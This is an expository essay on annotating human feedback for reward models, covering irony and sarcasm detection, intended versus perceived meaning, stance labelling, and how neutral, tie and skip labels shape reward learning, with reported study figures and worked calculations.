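Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built a two-player game in which a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes. Each shape was worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the other player, the teacher, could see the values. After each round the teacher sent the learner comments. The researchers first recorded 104 pairs of people playing ten rounds each, then had new human teachers play with artificial learners.

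The "literal" learner used VADER to score each comment's sentiment and identified which shapes the comment referred to. "Good job" referred to the shapes the robot had just collected, "top left would have been better" to the shapes in that corner, and a remark about pink squares to pink squares. The learner then estimated a value for each kind of shape by linear regression of the sentiment scores on the shapes the comments referred to.

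The "pragmatic" learner added two assumptions about how people talk. The first was that a teacher who mentioned something without detectable sentiment, as in "pink circles", mildly approved of it. This default is in effect a rule for vague text. The second was that teachers mention what matters, so the learner lowered its estimates for every kind of shape a comment left out.

With live teachers, the literal learner averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners had scored 44.3%, but they could see their score after each round. A neural network trained directly on the earlier games got 35.0%, about the same as the literal learner. The pragmatic learner's advantage was largest for comments that described the shapes. When the researchers replayed only those comments from the recorded games, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2% and the literal learner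 40.6%.

So what teachers left unsaid was informative. But the pragmatic learner would also have misread irony, because it started from the same VADER score and its pragmatic assumptions only filled gaps in a comment, without ever reversing its meaning. If a frustrated teacher had written "Great, more yellow ones", both learners would have raised their estimate for yellow shapes.

People's choice of words can also reveal their preferences. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) had people ask an assistant for flights over several rounds. A user who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when it is also the most expensive one shows that they like the airline, but perhaps nothing about their price preferences. A model that accounted for why the user chose those words was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that used the request only to identify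 a flight.

### When the plain reading is better

The second experiment found a drawback as well as a benefit. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked people to act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. The guides knew how a mushroom's value depended on its colour and texture, but the tourists did not. Guides could give an instruction, such as to take the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that spots are worth +1. Some tourists would visit only the patch the guide could see, and others would go on to patches that neither they nor the guide had seen. After excluding people who failed basic checks, the researchers had 2,772 messages from 99 guides.

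The researchers gave these messages to simulated tourists. A literal tourist followed an instruction if the named mushroom was in the patch and otherwise picked at random. Given a description, it ruled out every set of values that contradicted the description. A pragmatic tourist used Bayes' rule to infer which values would have led a helpful guide to choose that message, while also estimating how far ahead the guide was planning.

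On future patches, the pragmatic tourist earned 0.94 points per mushroom on average and the literal tourist 0.79. All of that advantage came from the 1,203 instructions, where pragmatic reading earned 0.423 points more than literal reading. It earned 0.067 points less on the 1,569 descriptions.

Instructions benefited because their literal meaning applies in so few situations. "Take the spotted red one" is useless in a patch without a spotted red mushroom, unless the tourist infers that the guide recommended it because spots or redness are valuable.

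The pragmatic tourist did worse with descriptions because it wrongly assumed that the guides cared only about how much the tourist earned and would exaggerate if that helped, for instance by calling spots +2 when they were worth +1. When a guide gave the value as +1, the pragmatic tourist therefore still thought +2 was quite possible. Real guides nearly always told the truth, so the literal tourist was right to take them at their word.

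An annotator who looks for irony runs a similar risk. If most users who write "Great answer, thanks" mean it, a suspicious annotator will label sincere praise as complaints. The mushroom study cannot show how common this error would be, because its guides picked messages from menus and could not be ironic.

### Is a literal learner safer?

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the strongest theoretical defence of literal reading. They consider a robot that infers what a person wants by watching them. Suppose it needs to know whether it may walk on the grass. If both the grass and the pavement are allowed, a person who is just going somewhere might take either, but a person teaching the robot would take the grass to show that it is allowed. So if the robot assumes it is being taught and sees someone on the pavement, it will conclude that the grass is off limits. That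 conclusion is too strong if the person just happened to go that way.

Call the ordinary person H₀ and the teacher H₁. The literal robot R₀ responds in the best possible way to H₀, and the pedagogic robot R₁ responds in the best possible way to H₁. U(H, R) is the payoff the two share, such as how accurately the robot infers the person's goal. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

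The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, and the last because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The middle one holds because the teacher's change in behaviour helps, or at least does not harm, a literal robot. So taking a teacher literally is never worse than mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher.

Data from people support the conclusion. Milli and Dragan used recordings of 60 people moving around a grid with three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or carry a penalty. Some people were playing only for points, while others knew a learner would watch them. The literal robot did better than the theory predicts. Even from people who were trying to teach, it inferred the rewards slightly more accurately than the pedagogic robot, although the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that only 70.0% of those people fitted the model of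 a teacher better than the model of an ordinary player. In simulations, a similar mixture reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's, so it explains only part of the result.

The middle step of the proof fails when users are ironic. A literal reader would label "Too long" correctly, but records praise if the user instead writes "Great, another ten-page answer". Ironic users rely on the reader to recognise the irony, and some may only be venting and not trying to teach anyone anything. If H₁ is an ironic user and R₁ a reader who expects irony, the first and last inequalities still hold, because each reader does best with the kind of user it expects. But the proof no longer ranks the two mismatches, so it cannot establish whether taking an ironic user literally is safer than suspecting a sincere user of irony.

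Whether a literal rule is more accurate than asking annotators to detect irony depends on how common irony is. Suppose an annotator catches 60% of ironic praise but mistakes 5% of sincere praise for irony. If a thousand comments include 500 pieces of sincere praise and 10 of ironic praise, this annotator records 25 sincere comments as complaints and 4 ironic ones as praise, undercounting approval by 21. A literal rule overcounts it by only 10. If a thousand comments on the long-winded answer include 200 pieces of each kind, the same annotator overcounts approval by 70 and the literal rule by 200. Milli and Dragan's advice therefore carries over to feedback in which irony is rare, though for a different reason from the one in their proof. It fails for responses that provoke a lot of irony.

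In Milli and Dragan's experiment, the pedagogic robot's model of teachers predicted their behaviour better than the literal model did, but it did not lead to better inferences about the rewards. They show with a small numerical example that one model can, in general, predict people's behaviour better than another and still be worse at inferring the reasons for it. By the same logic, a more sophisticated classifier that predicts users' words well may still be poor at inferring whether they were satisfied.

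### Recording both readings

SENTIPOLC avoided choosing between the rules by recording both answers. Each tweet has six yes-or-no fields. One marks whether the tweet expresses an opinion and another whether it is ironic. Two record whether its overall meaning is positive or negative, and two do the same for its literal wording. Both fields in a pair can be "yes", for mixed feelings, or "no", for neutral ones. The ten-page comment, written as a complaint, would count as ironic, literally positive and negative overall. In a similar example from the organisers, the writer claims to trust the new government a lot, about as much as they trust their mother when she tries to send an email.

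The second layer takes less work than labelling everything twice, because the literal fields copy the overall ones when a tweet is not ironic. Of the 6,421 tweets left over from the 2014 competition, annotators had to judge the literal wording of only 806. Two people labelled each of these, a third settled disagreements, and the majority decided each field.

Those 806 tweets also test the claim that literal labels are easy to reproduce. The first two annotators agreed with a kappa of only 0.538, and 0.605 on a second batch. Another example in the guidelines shows why. It reports ice-cold applause for Monti in the Senate and adds "Excellent." The organisers marked its wording as mixed, but an annotator could reasonably have decided that one half outweighed the other. A literal rule may be consistent on ordinary comments, but it needs to be consistent on ironic ones, and people found it hard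 to agree on the surface meaning of those. VADER would be perfectly consistent on the same tweets, but only because the decision is already built into its word list.

The scheme was also difficult for untrained workers. When the organisers paid people online to label new tweets, some returned combinations that the rules did not allow, such as marking a tweet as ironic but without an opinion. The organisers corrected these automatically. The workers also marked far fewer tweets as positive or negative than the experts had in the older data. The organisers therefore added two expert judgements to the crowd's label for each new tweet in the test set and took the majority.

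The rules require annotators to label an ironic tweet as either positive or negative overall, never mixed or neutral. If the same rule applied to chatbot feedback, an annotator who can tell that a user is joking but not whether the user is pleased would have to guess.

Two layers let the developer of a reward model postpone the choice of rule. The developer can count how many complaints look like praise, which gives q directly, and see whether they cluster around particular kinds of response. The developer can then train two reward models on the same comments, one using each layer. Any difference in how the two score long-winded answers would come from the rule, not from a change of annotators.

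## Labelling what the writer meant

Only the writer of a tweet knows for certain what it meant, so SENTIPOLC's annotators had to guess when they recorded what each tweet conveyed overall. Every project with an intended-meaning rule has this problem. The rule is still the right one for a reward model, which should learn whether users were satisfied, whatever words they chose.

Few researchers have checked such guesses against what the writers report, as *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) notes in its review of work on labelling emotions and opinions. At least one study has tested this directly for irony.

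### Asking the authors

For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had already posted. Users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it to say the same thing plainly. One contributor had thanked a writer for being so entertaining at a book signing, and explained that the writer had berated them there. The researchers rejected tweets less than 48 hours old so that nobody could write examples for the study, and a linguist removed those with unclear explanations. That left 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets.

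Three outsiders then labelled each tweet in a test set, and the majority decided. The outsiders shared a gender and a country, because earlier studies had found that both affect how people understand sarcasm. Even so, they agreed with each other only modestly, with kappas of 0.36 to 0.39 between pairs. Their majority labels compare with the authors' own as follows:

| | Outsiders said sarcastic | Outsiders said not sarcastic | Total |
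|---|---|---|---|
| Author meant it sarcastically | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Author meant it sincerely | 50 | 322 | 372 |

The outsiders labelled 70% of the sarcastic tweets and 13% of the sincere ones as sarcastic. Because far more of the tweets were sincere than sarcastic, 45% of those the outsiders labelled sarcastic were sincere.

### When guessing pays off

These rates make it possible to test the intended-meaning rule against the literal one. Take a set of comments that all use words of praise, and suppose annotators reverse the label of any comment that seems ironic to them. Let π be the share of the comments that are ironic, h the share of ironic comments that annotators catch (0.70) and f the share of sincere comments that they wrongly reverse (0.13). A literal rule gets every ironic comment wrong and every sincere one right, so its error rate is simply π. For the intended-meaning rule,

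error rate = π(1 − h) + (1 − π)f

Out of a thousand comments with 5% irony, 50 are ironic. Annotators catch 35 of them and miss 15, but they also turn 128 sincere thank-yous into complaints. That makes 143 wrong labels, against 50 for the literal rule. The two rules do equally well when the number of ironic comments put right equals the number of sincere ones spoiled, which happens when πh = (1 − π)f, or

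π = f / (f + h) ≈ 0.16

| Share of the praise that is ironic | Wrong labels under the literal rule | Wrong labels under the intended-meaning rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 15.1% |
| 16% | 16% | 16.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 21.7% |

The last row matches the long-winded answer from the earlier example. Ordinary text is usually less ironic than that. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, cite 8–12% as the usual rate of sarcasm. SENTIPOLC's counts imply that about 13% of its purely positive wording carried a negative meaning. At these rates, the literal rule makes fewer mistakes.

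Training annotators to catch more irony would barely help when irony is rare. If 5% of comments were ironic, an annotator who caught all of them but reversed 13% of the sincere ones would get about 13% of the labels wrong. To beat the literal rule on the same comments while catching 70% of the irony, annotators would have to reverse fewer than 3.7% of the sincere ones. Under a sensible version of the rule, annotators would therefore reverse a comment only on strong evidence, such as an earlier request for a shorter answer.

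Counting wrong labels slightly understates the value of the intended-meaning rule for a developer who cares only about the overall approval rate. Missed irony and false alarms partly cancel out in that rate, and the intended-meaning rule gives the more accurate estimate once irony exceeds about 9%.

The intended-meaning rule can also preserve a ranking that the literal rule loses. Suppose two answers receive only words of praise, all of it sincere for the first answer and 30% of it ironic for the second. Under the literal rule, both have 100% approval, so the reward model has no reason to prefer either. Under the intended-meaning rule, recorded approval is 87% for the first and 70% for the second. The first figure is too low, but the order is right. The order stays right for any two answers as long as annotators reverse a larger share of ironic comments than of sincere ones, and do so at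 the same rates for both answers. A developer with plenty of comments might therefore prefer the intended-meaning rule even when irony is well below 16%, because random false alarms average out over many comments, while more comments can't restore a distinction that the literal rule doesn't record.

The false alarms may not be random. Annotators may be quicker to suspect sarcasm in gushing thanks than in a quiet "that works", in which case the answers that delight people most would lose the most reward. Oprea and Magdy's counts don't show which sincere tweets the outsiders mistook for sarcasm.

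The 16% break-even point is also rough, since sampling error alone could put it anywhere between about 13% and 20%. All the data come from one set of English tweets, nearly all by people in Britain and the United States. Contributors picked their own examples, which may be clearer than average. The outsiders judged the tweets without context. They also voted in threes, and a lone annotator would probably do worse. Abu Farha and colleagues found that majority votes beat individual people on sarcasm labelled by its own writers.

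The weakest assumption is that irony completely reverses the meaning. One joke in the iSarcasm data says that the worst part of quitting cigarettes is meeting old classmates at a vape shop. The joke is an exaggeration, and it would be silly to read it as praise for quitting. Most of SENTIPOLC's ironic tweets were not complete reversals either. The calculation describes a crude form of the intended-meaning rule, because a good annotator would not flip labels mechanically, but even a good annotator has to notice the irony first.

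### What the annotator gets to see

Abu Farha and colleagues found that some of the hardest examples needed extra context. Jang and Frassinelli built their Conversational Sarcasm Corpus to supply that context. They asked 188 people to imagine conversations with someone called Steve and type their replies. In one scene, Steve gives you a watering can although you own no plants, and one participant replied, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." Participants rated how sarcastic they had been, on a scale from 1 to 6, only after replying to every scene, so the question could not prompt them to be sarcastic. Four to six observers then read the scenes and rated the replies on the same scale.

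When Jang and Frassinelli reduced the ratings to yes or no, speakers had called 31% of about 7,000 replies sarcastic and observers 34%. Observers therefore found about 9% more sarcasm than speakers intended, compared with 28% more in the iSarcasm test set. Context may explain the smaller difference, but so may the different kinds of text, and the totals can be similar even when speakers and observers disagree about many individual replies. Some observers found sarcasm where there was little sign of it. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), which used the corpus for a competition on predicting disagreement, gives the example of a scene in which Steve says "hi!" and the speaker replies "hi". Two of the four observers gave this the lowest rating, one gave it a 2 and one a 3.

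Jang and Frassinelli also trained three small language models on each set of labels. With the scenes included, the models' F-scores were 0.72–0.73 on the observers' labels and 0.67–0.68 on the speakers'. An F-score combines the share of sarcastic replies a model catches with the share of the replies it labels sarcastic that really are. Observers' judgements are easier to predict because observers, like the models, have only the text. Averaging several observers may also have removed some noise that remains in a single speaker's rating. Either way, a classifier that predicts annotators' labels well may be noticeably worse at predicting what users meant.

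More context is not always better. Joseph, Friedland and colleagues (2017), in *ConStance*, tested this for stance, a writer's position for, against or neutral towards a named target. They took 562 tweets about the 2016 American election and asked online workers whether each writer supported Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton. Every tweet appeared in six versions:

- the tweet alone
- with the writer's name and picture
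- with the full profile
- with the writer's two previous tweets
- with the two previous political tweets
- with the party on the writer's voter registration

At least three workers judged each version. For only 43% of the tweets did all six versions produce the same majority label.

A tweet such as "Settling in for #debatenight Hoping to hear an adult conversation" could come from either side. Its writer's profile mentioned enjoying Hillary Clinton and progressive politics, so the writer very likely supported Clinton. To test which context improved the labels, the researchers judged the stances of 318 other users from their full timelines and checked classifiers against those judgements. A classifier trained on labels made from the tweets alone had an average F-score of 0.61. The score rose to 0.71 when the labellers also saw the writer's two previous tweets.

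The researchers also built a statistical model to estimate how each kind of context distorts a writer's stance. It assumes that each context has some probability of changing how the true stance appears, and that each worker has their own probabilities of misreading the apparent stance. The method alternates between estimating the stances and these probabilities until both stabilize. A classifier trained this way scored 0.77.

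By the paper's estimates, even a perfect annotator who saw only the tweet would recognise a Trump supporter only about 65% of the time and would otherwise choose "neutral". Workers who saw the party registration made the opposite error, picking a side where the model's label was neutral. The researchers reviewed 90 disputed tweets by hand and found that these workers had often relied on the party and paid too little attention to the text.

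For chatbot feedback, this is a reason to show annotators the conversation and perhaps not much else. Two earlier requests for brevity are evidence of what the user meant by the ten-page comment. A note that the user complains a lot is more like a party registration, because it describes the user in general, and it could lead an annotator to read sincere thanks as ironic.

A user's history can still be very informative. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) removed tags such as #sarcasm from tweets and tested whether models could predict which tweets their authors had tagged. On about 27,000 tweets, a model given only the author's earlier tweets scored 0.92, compared with 0.86 for a model given only the tweet itself. The first model may have scored well partly by recognising the kind of account that uses such tags.

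On a smaller set of 701 tweets, history predicted the authors' tags with an F-score of 0.83 and outsiders' labels with 0.55. Outsiders judged 217 of the 407 tagged tweets not sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy conclude that intended and perceived sarcasm are different things. The gap between the scores is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a high F-score is easier to get for a common label, and 58% of the tweets had tags while outsiders called only 27% sarcastic. The 217 rejected tags are stronger evidence, although some people tag a tweet because sarcasm is its subject.

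### Checking against a survey

Annotators can also misjudge writers who aren't being ironic. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, used a series of surveys in which some respondents gave their Twitter names. Five of the researchers labelled 1,372 tweets by 1,129 of these people for their stance on Trump, face masks, lockdowns or Covid vaccines, and compared the labels with the survey answers.

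Excluding people who gave neutral answers, about 30% of the users whom annotators labelled as pro-vaccine or pro-mask had said the opposite in the survey, as had about 25% of those labelled as anti-Trump. These figures would probably be lower for the general public, because the researchers tried to sample equal numbers of supporters and opponents on each subject. In the survey itself, strong supporters of vaccines outnumbered strong opponents by three to one.

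Timing explains part of the mismatch. Many people answered the survey before vaccines existed and tweeted after they had been vaccinated, so both the answer and the label could be right. But when the same person took the survey twice, the two answers matched more often than a tweet and a survey answer did, however long the gap between them. Changes of mind therefore don't explain all of the mismatch. Some people may also say things on Twitter that they would not tell a pollster, or the reverse, and a survey answer is an imperfect record of what someone thinks.

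Annotators did worst with neutral respondents, whom they almost never identified, partly because people tend to tweet once they have made up their minds. Annotators also struggled with lockdowns, because so many tweets complained about a side effect. Parents who said that homeschooling had exhausted them, for example, often supported the lockdown. Chatbot users do something similar when they complain about an answer's length but use the answer anyway.

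The annotators' confidence helped predict whether they would agree. They agreed on almost every tweet when both were very confident, but their agreement on lockdowns fell to a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40 when neither was. However, the researchers reserved "very confident" for tweets that state a position outright, which ironic praise never does.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

People labelling sarcasm usually agree poorly. Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2017), in *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*, started with about 10,000 replies from online debates. Five to seven untrained workers judged each reply, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.23. Recruiting many more workers and including some clear-cut cases raised it only to 0.387. None of the first six workers called the reply "And this is a bad thing?" sarcastic, but about half did when the researchers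 collected 25 judgements. Swanson and colleagues suggest that its writer may have been ambiguous on purpose, in which case even the writer's own label might not settle whether it was sarcastic.

Annotators can do much better. In *Yor-Sarc*, Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov (2026) had three native speakers of Yorùbá, a West African language, independently label 436 short texts. The annotators followed guidelines written with Yorùbá culture in mind, which the researchers had refined on 20 practice examples. All three agreed on 83% of the texts, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77.

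Shared culture probably helps people recognise what a writer means. Oprea and Magdy describe an earlier experiment in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had labelled for sarcasm. The two groups disagreed with each other more than either disagreed internally, and the Indian linguists disagreed among themselves more than the Americans did. If Jimoh and colleagues' annotators share a background with the writers, they presumably agree partly because they understand what the writers meant.

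But the Yorùbá dataset has no labels from the writers themselves, so nobody can tell how much. As with the hate-speech guidelines, kappa can be high even when annotators share the same mistakes. Suppose ten out of a hundred comments are ironic, and the guidelines tell annotators to label any comment beginning with "Great" as ironic and the rest as sincere. Twenty comments begin that way, and five of those are ironic. Every annotator gives the same labels, so kappa is 1. But they have mislabelled fifteen sincere comments and missed five ironic ones, which is twice as many mistakes as the literal rule would make.

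Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because two people who give opposite answers can't both be right about what a writer meant. The two Yorùbá annotators who differed most gave different labels to 69 texts. If each text had a definite meaning, at least one of the two was wrong about 35 or more of them, or 8% of the dataset. Agreement doesn't set a maximum number of errors, since all three annotators could be wrong about a text on which they agree.

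Even with good guidelines, the annotators used different thresholds. One labelled 46% of the texts sarcastic and another 31%. Jimoh and colleagues attribute this to how much evidence each person wanted before calling a text sarcastic, and don't regard it as error. That is fair if the aim is to record how people interpret a text. But labels for a reward model need to show whether the user was pleased, and for that purpose at least one of the thresholds is wrong.

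### Language models as judges of irony

A language model can read a whole conversation quickly and cheaply, so a developer might hope it would follow a rule to label what the writer meant better than hurried workers do. Recent results are mixed, and most come from models weaker than the best ones now available.

*SarcasmReasoner* (2026) tested models that take in video and sound as well as text, without training them for the task. The best, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Omni, had an average F-score of 63% on MUStARD++, a collection of television clips, and 65% on a second dataset. Conventional classifiers trained for the task reached 70% and 74%. With extra training, a 7-billion-parameter model did better than the larger model and slightly better than the conventional classifiers. A developer may therefore get better results by training a modest model on examples of irony than by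 using a larger model without extra training.

The labels in MUStARD, the dataset that MUStARD++ extends, come from people who watched the clips. Jang and Frassinelli report that two annotators labelled each clip and that their agreement was low for most clips (kappa 0.23). A model that scores well on labels like these has learned to agree with viewers, who may have missed what the scriptwriter intended.

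Models that misjudge sarcasm both miss it and find it where there is none. *Commander-GPT* (2025) found that language models often chose the surface meaning over the implied one. One method took a tweet that a welcome centre was "hopping today" as a sincere report of a busy place, while another tended to treat any hashtag as a sign of sarcasm. In *Sarc7*, most of the models that tended to mistake deadpan sarcasm for sincerity also mistook sincere remarks for sarcasm, most often the deadpan type. The two are easy to confuse because deadpan irony looks just like sincerity, so a prompt telling the model to be more alert to irony could easily produce more false alarms.

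False alarms were also the main drawback in *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach for assessing the accuracy*, which compared a language model with five people on 801 Canadian tweets about public-health measures. The tweets were labelled for stance, and irony was not examined separately. The model caught 63% of the tweets that opposed the measures, slightly more than most of the annotators, who caught between 54% and 61%. But it also labelled 16% of the other tweets as opposed, compared with at most 6% for the people. By the logic of the break-even calculation, the extra false alarms outweigh the extra correct detections unless opposition is very common.

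That comparison also has no answers from the people who wrote the tweets. It estimates each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the judges, so it would probably miss an insult too veiled for any of them to notice.

Chatbot developers can find out what a writer meant more easily than most of these researchers could, because the writer is still in the conversation. A developer could take a random sample of users who have just written apparent praise and ask them whether the answer helped. A few hundred replies would give a first estimate of how much of the praise is ironic. Annotators and language models could then label the same comments without seeing the replies. Comparing their labels with the replies would give values of h and f for chatbot feedback, to replace those borrowed from Twitter. Annoyed users may be the most likely to ignore the question, so the developer would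 also need to check who replied.

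## Marking vague text as unknown, neutral or tied

Asking users what they meant works only if they reply and have an opinion to report. Someone who writes "Hm, interesting." may do neither, so annotators need an option besides approval and disapproval. Many labelling schemes include one, called something like "neutral", "unknown", "tie" or "skip". But annotators use it for different situations, and a developer who treats them alike will give some responses the wrong reward.

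### What an annotator may mean by "unknown"

| What the annotator means | Example | What follows for the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The writer has a neutral opinion | "It's okay, neither good nor bad." | Approval is middling |
| The text gives no evidence of an opinion | "Hm, interesting." | Nothing |
| Two responses are equally good | Two correct answers to a question about the capital of France | The reward gap is close to zero |
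| The annotator cannot rank two responses | A funny reply that skips a step and a dull one that is complete | No single gap describes the pair |

Developers usually record a neutral opinion or a tie as 0.5, and leave an item out when evidence is missing. An omitted comparison adds nothing to the loss, while one labelled 0.5 gives the loss a slope of σ(g) − 0.5, which pulls the reward gap g towards zero from either side. If the reward model currently predicts a gap of 2.20, then σ(g) is 0.9 and the slope is 0.4. A hard label for the favoured response pulls the other way with a slope of only 0.1, so it takes four of them to balance one tie.

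A tie between two correct answers should have this effect. But if the annotator had no idea which response was better, a label of 0.5 records a judgement that they are equally good, which the annotator never made. Labelling a single comment such as "Hm, interesting." as 0.5 causes the same problem. It pulls the reward towards zero, the level at which half of users approve, although the comment is no evidence that half of them do. The "pragmatic" learner in the robot game even treated such comments as mild approval.

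### Neutral and "no clue" in stance data

Researchers who label stance have also faced this problem. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, asked online workers for the stance of thousands of tweets towards one of five targets, such as Hillary Clinton or the legalisation of abortion. Workers could answer that the writer supported the target, opposed it or was neutral, or that there was "no clue in the tweet to reveal the stance". The instructions allowed "neutral" only if something in the tweet suggested neutrality, such as an observation that Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses. The lack of a stance for or against was not enough.

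Workers marked fewer than 1% of the tweets as neutral, so the researchers merged "neutral" and "no clue" into a single label, "neither". The merger lost little information because nearly all the tweets in the new category had been marked "no clue". For the same reason, anyone who later reads "neither" as "neutral" will misinterpret almost all of them.

The researchers collected tweets by searching for hashtags such as #HillNo, then deleted the hashtag so that it wouldn't reveal the writer's stance. A worker might therefore find no clue in a tweet whose writer had declared their opposition to Clinton in the deleted hashtag. "No clue" correctly describes the text the worker saw, but labelling the tweet "neutral" would misstate the writer's view.

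Not every vague tweet fell under the separate option for missing evidence. A vague tweet could be labelled "neither" if most workers saw no clue to its stance. But if it merely repeated somebody else's support for the target, for example by quoting a news story, the instructions told workers to label it as support even when they could not infer the writer's own view. The researchers also excluded the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% of workers agreed, and they suspect that some of these were too vague or ungrammatical to label.

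In *Voting Booklet Bias*, Egli, Mamié and colleagues (2023) studied whether the booklets that the Swiss government sends to voters present each issue in a balanced way. Their classifier could only answer "for" or "against", so they labelled a statement neutral if its probability of "for" was close to one half, though they conceded that "neither" might be more accurate. "Close" meant within one standard deviation of one half, with the standard deviation calculated from the probabilities for all statements on the same issue. The same probability could therefore count as neutral on one issue and favourable on another.

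Under this rule, a neutral statement is one the classifier could not identify as for or against. One such statement, in the chapter on an initiative to ban factory farming, is that Switzerland already has one of the world's strictest animal-protection laws. Many readers would take that as an argument against the initiative. If a classifier often misses arguments like this, a one-sided booklet can look balanced.

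### When a neutral label breaks a chain

Ameen, Brown and colleagues (2025) ran into a different problem in *TruthStance*. They collected 24,352 posts from the social network Truth Social, with more than half a million comments, and labelled comments as for, against or neutral towards the message they answered. Their "neutral" label combines replies that are irrelevant, vague, purely expressive, off-topic or promotional with replies to messages that make no clear claim. A language model gave this label to 24,640 of the 107,873 comments it annotated, or 23%.

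Ameen and colleagues also inferred what people deep in a conversation thought of the original post by following the chain of replies. Someone who disagrees with a critic of the post presumably agrees with the post. A neutral reply breaks the chain, because agreeing with "lol" doesn't show what someone thinks of the post above it. The researchers therefore excluded every branch below a neutral reply from this part of the analysis, even if someone further down had plainly stated their opinion of the original post.

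Separate labels for advertisements and vague remarks would have kept some of these branches from being excluded. Replies to an advertisement are probably about the advertisement, so excluding them does little harm. But replies to a vague remark may well return to the subject, and an annotator could compare those directly with the original post.

Mixing the meanings also makes the results harder to interpret. The share of neutral replies rises from 16.0% among direct replies to 31.4%, 46.1%, 54.7% and 60.1% at the next four levels, which Ameen and colleagues tentatively attribute to people drifting off the subject or engaging less with the original claim. But if every reply had the same 16% chance of being neutral, and everything below a neutral reply also counted as neutral, the shares would be 16%, 29%, 41%, 50% and 58%, close to the published figures. Most of the apparent drift could therefore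 come from the labelling rule, unless the exclusion rule applied to these figures too, in which case the resemblance is a coincidence.

### Ties and skips in reward learning

Reward learning has had separate options for ties and missing judgements since Christiano and colleagues built their pipeline. Contractors could press "tie" if two clips looked about the same, and the researchers counted that as 50/50. If the clips were confusing or hard to evaluate, contractors could press "can't tell", and the researchers left that comparison out of the data.

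The distinction between ties and "can't tell" needed further rules. In one task, a robot had to balance a pendulum that sometimes swung out of view. Contractors were told to expect many ties when the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" when it was off the screen. But if one clip showed an upright pendulum and the other showed none, they were to prefer the clip with the upright pendulum. That rule turns a missing observation into a preference, on the reasonable guess that a pendulum out of view is not well balanced. Contractors who judged Atari games were also told to minimize "can't tell" answers unless they were truly confused.

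Christiano and colleagues note that ties are useful for training the reward model as long as they are not too common. If every label were a tie, a reward model could fit the data perfectly by giving every clip the same score, and the robot would learn nothing from those scores.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used simulated teachers who knew the true reward to test several ways of comparing two clips of a robot's behaviour. An "equal" teacher answered 50/50 when the clips earned nearly the same reward. A "skip" teacher refused to answer when both clips earned very little, on the theory that a person who sees no desirable behaviour in either would rather not choose. Both thresholds were a tenth of what the robot currently earned in an average clip.

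Learners trained to make a four-legged robot walk did better with either of these teachers than with one who always picked the clip with the higher reward. A likely reason is that a teacher who must always choose gives the same hard label for a trivial difference as for a huge one, and training on a hard label keeps pushing the two clips' predicted rewards further apart. Wrong labels did more damage, and learners often performed poorly when a teacher made mistakes 10% of the time or chose with some randomness.

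These results support recording real ties as 50/50, but not confusion, because the simulations didn't include confused teachers. The "equal" teacher recorded a tie only after checking the true rewards. The results also suggest that a missing label often does less harm than a wrong one.

"Skip" has no fixed meaning. In Lee and colleagues' algorithm it means that both clips are poor, although they describe the skipped pairs as similar when they discuss their results. In *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) it means that two clips are too similar to compare, which Lee and colleagues' "equal" teacher would label a tie. Christiano and colleagues' "can't tell" covers clips that the contractor did not understand. A developer who pools data from several projects and deletes everything marked "skip" would delete three kinds of evidence.

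Mu and colleagues use the skipped pairs to help choose later questions. They train a network to place two clips close together if a teacher skipped the pair and far apart if the teacher ranked it clearly, and then they mostly ask about clips that are far apart. In a small test on a walking task, with three runs of 100 labels for each method, human labellers gave a clear answer to 63% of the questions chosen this way, against 53% for a competing method. Their answers matched the true reward 87% of the time, against 67% for the competing method.

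This works because skipping these clips is evidence that their true rewards are close. In another of Mu and colleagues' tests, people answered less often, and less accurately, when the true rewards were closer together. An annotator who skips a playful reply because they can't tell whether it is a joke gives no evidence that the rewards are close. Steering questions away from confusing pairs would also mean collecting the fewest labels on the text that annotators find hardest to judge.

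### Does a tie mean equal quality?

On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and pick the better answer or declare a draw. In three public datasets of these comparisons, 30–40% are draws. The usual rating systems, which come from chess and other games, treat a draw as evidence that the two chatbots are equally good and move their ratings closer together.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, doubted this and tried ignoring draws when updating the ratings. Accuracy in predicting the result of each new contest, including draws, improved by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen contests made almost no difference, so updating on draws was making the ratings worse. The improvement is small, though, and with the chess system Elo, accuracy on one dataset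 rose from 43.9% to 45.0%.

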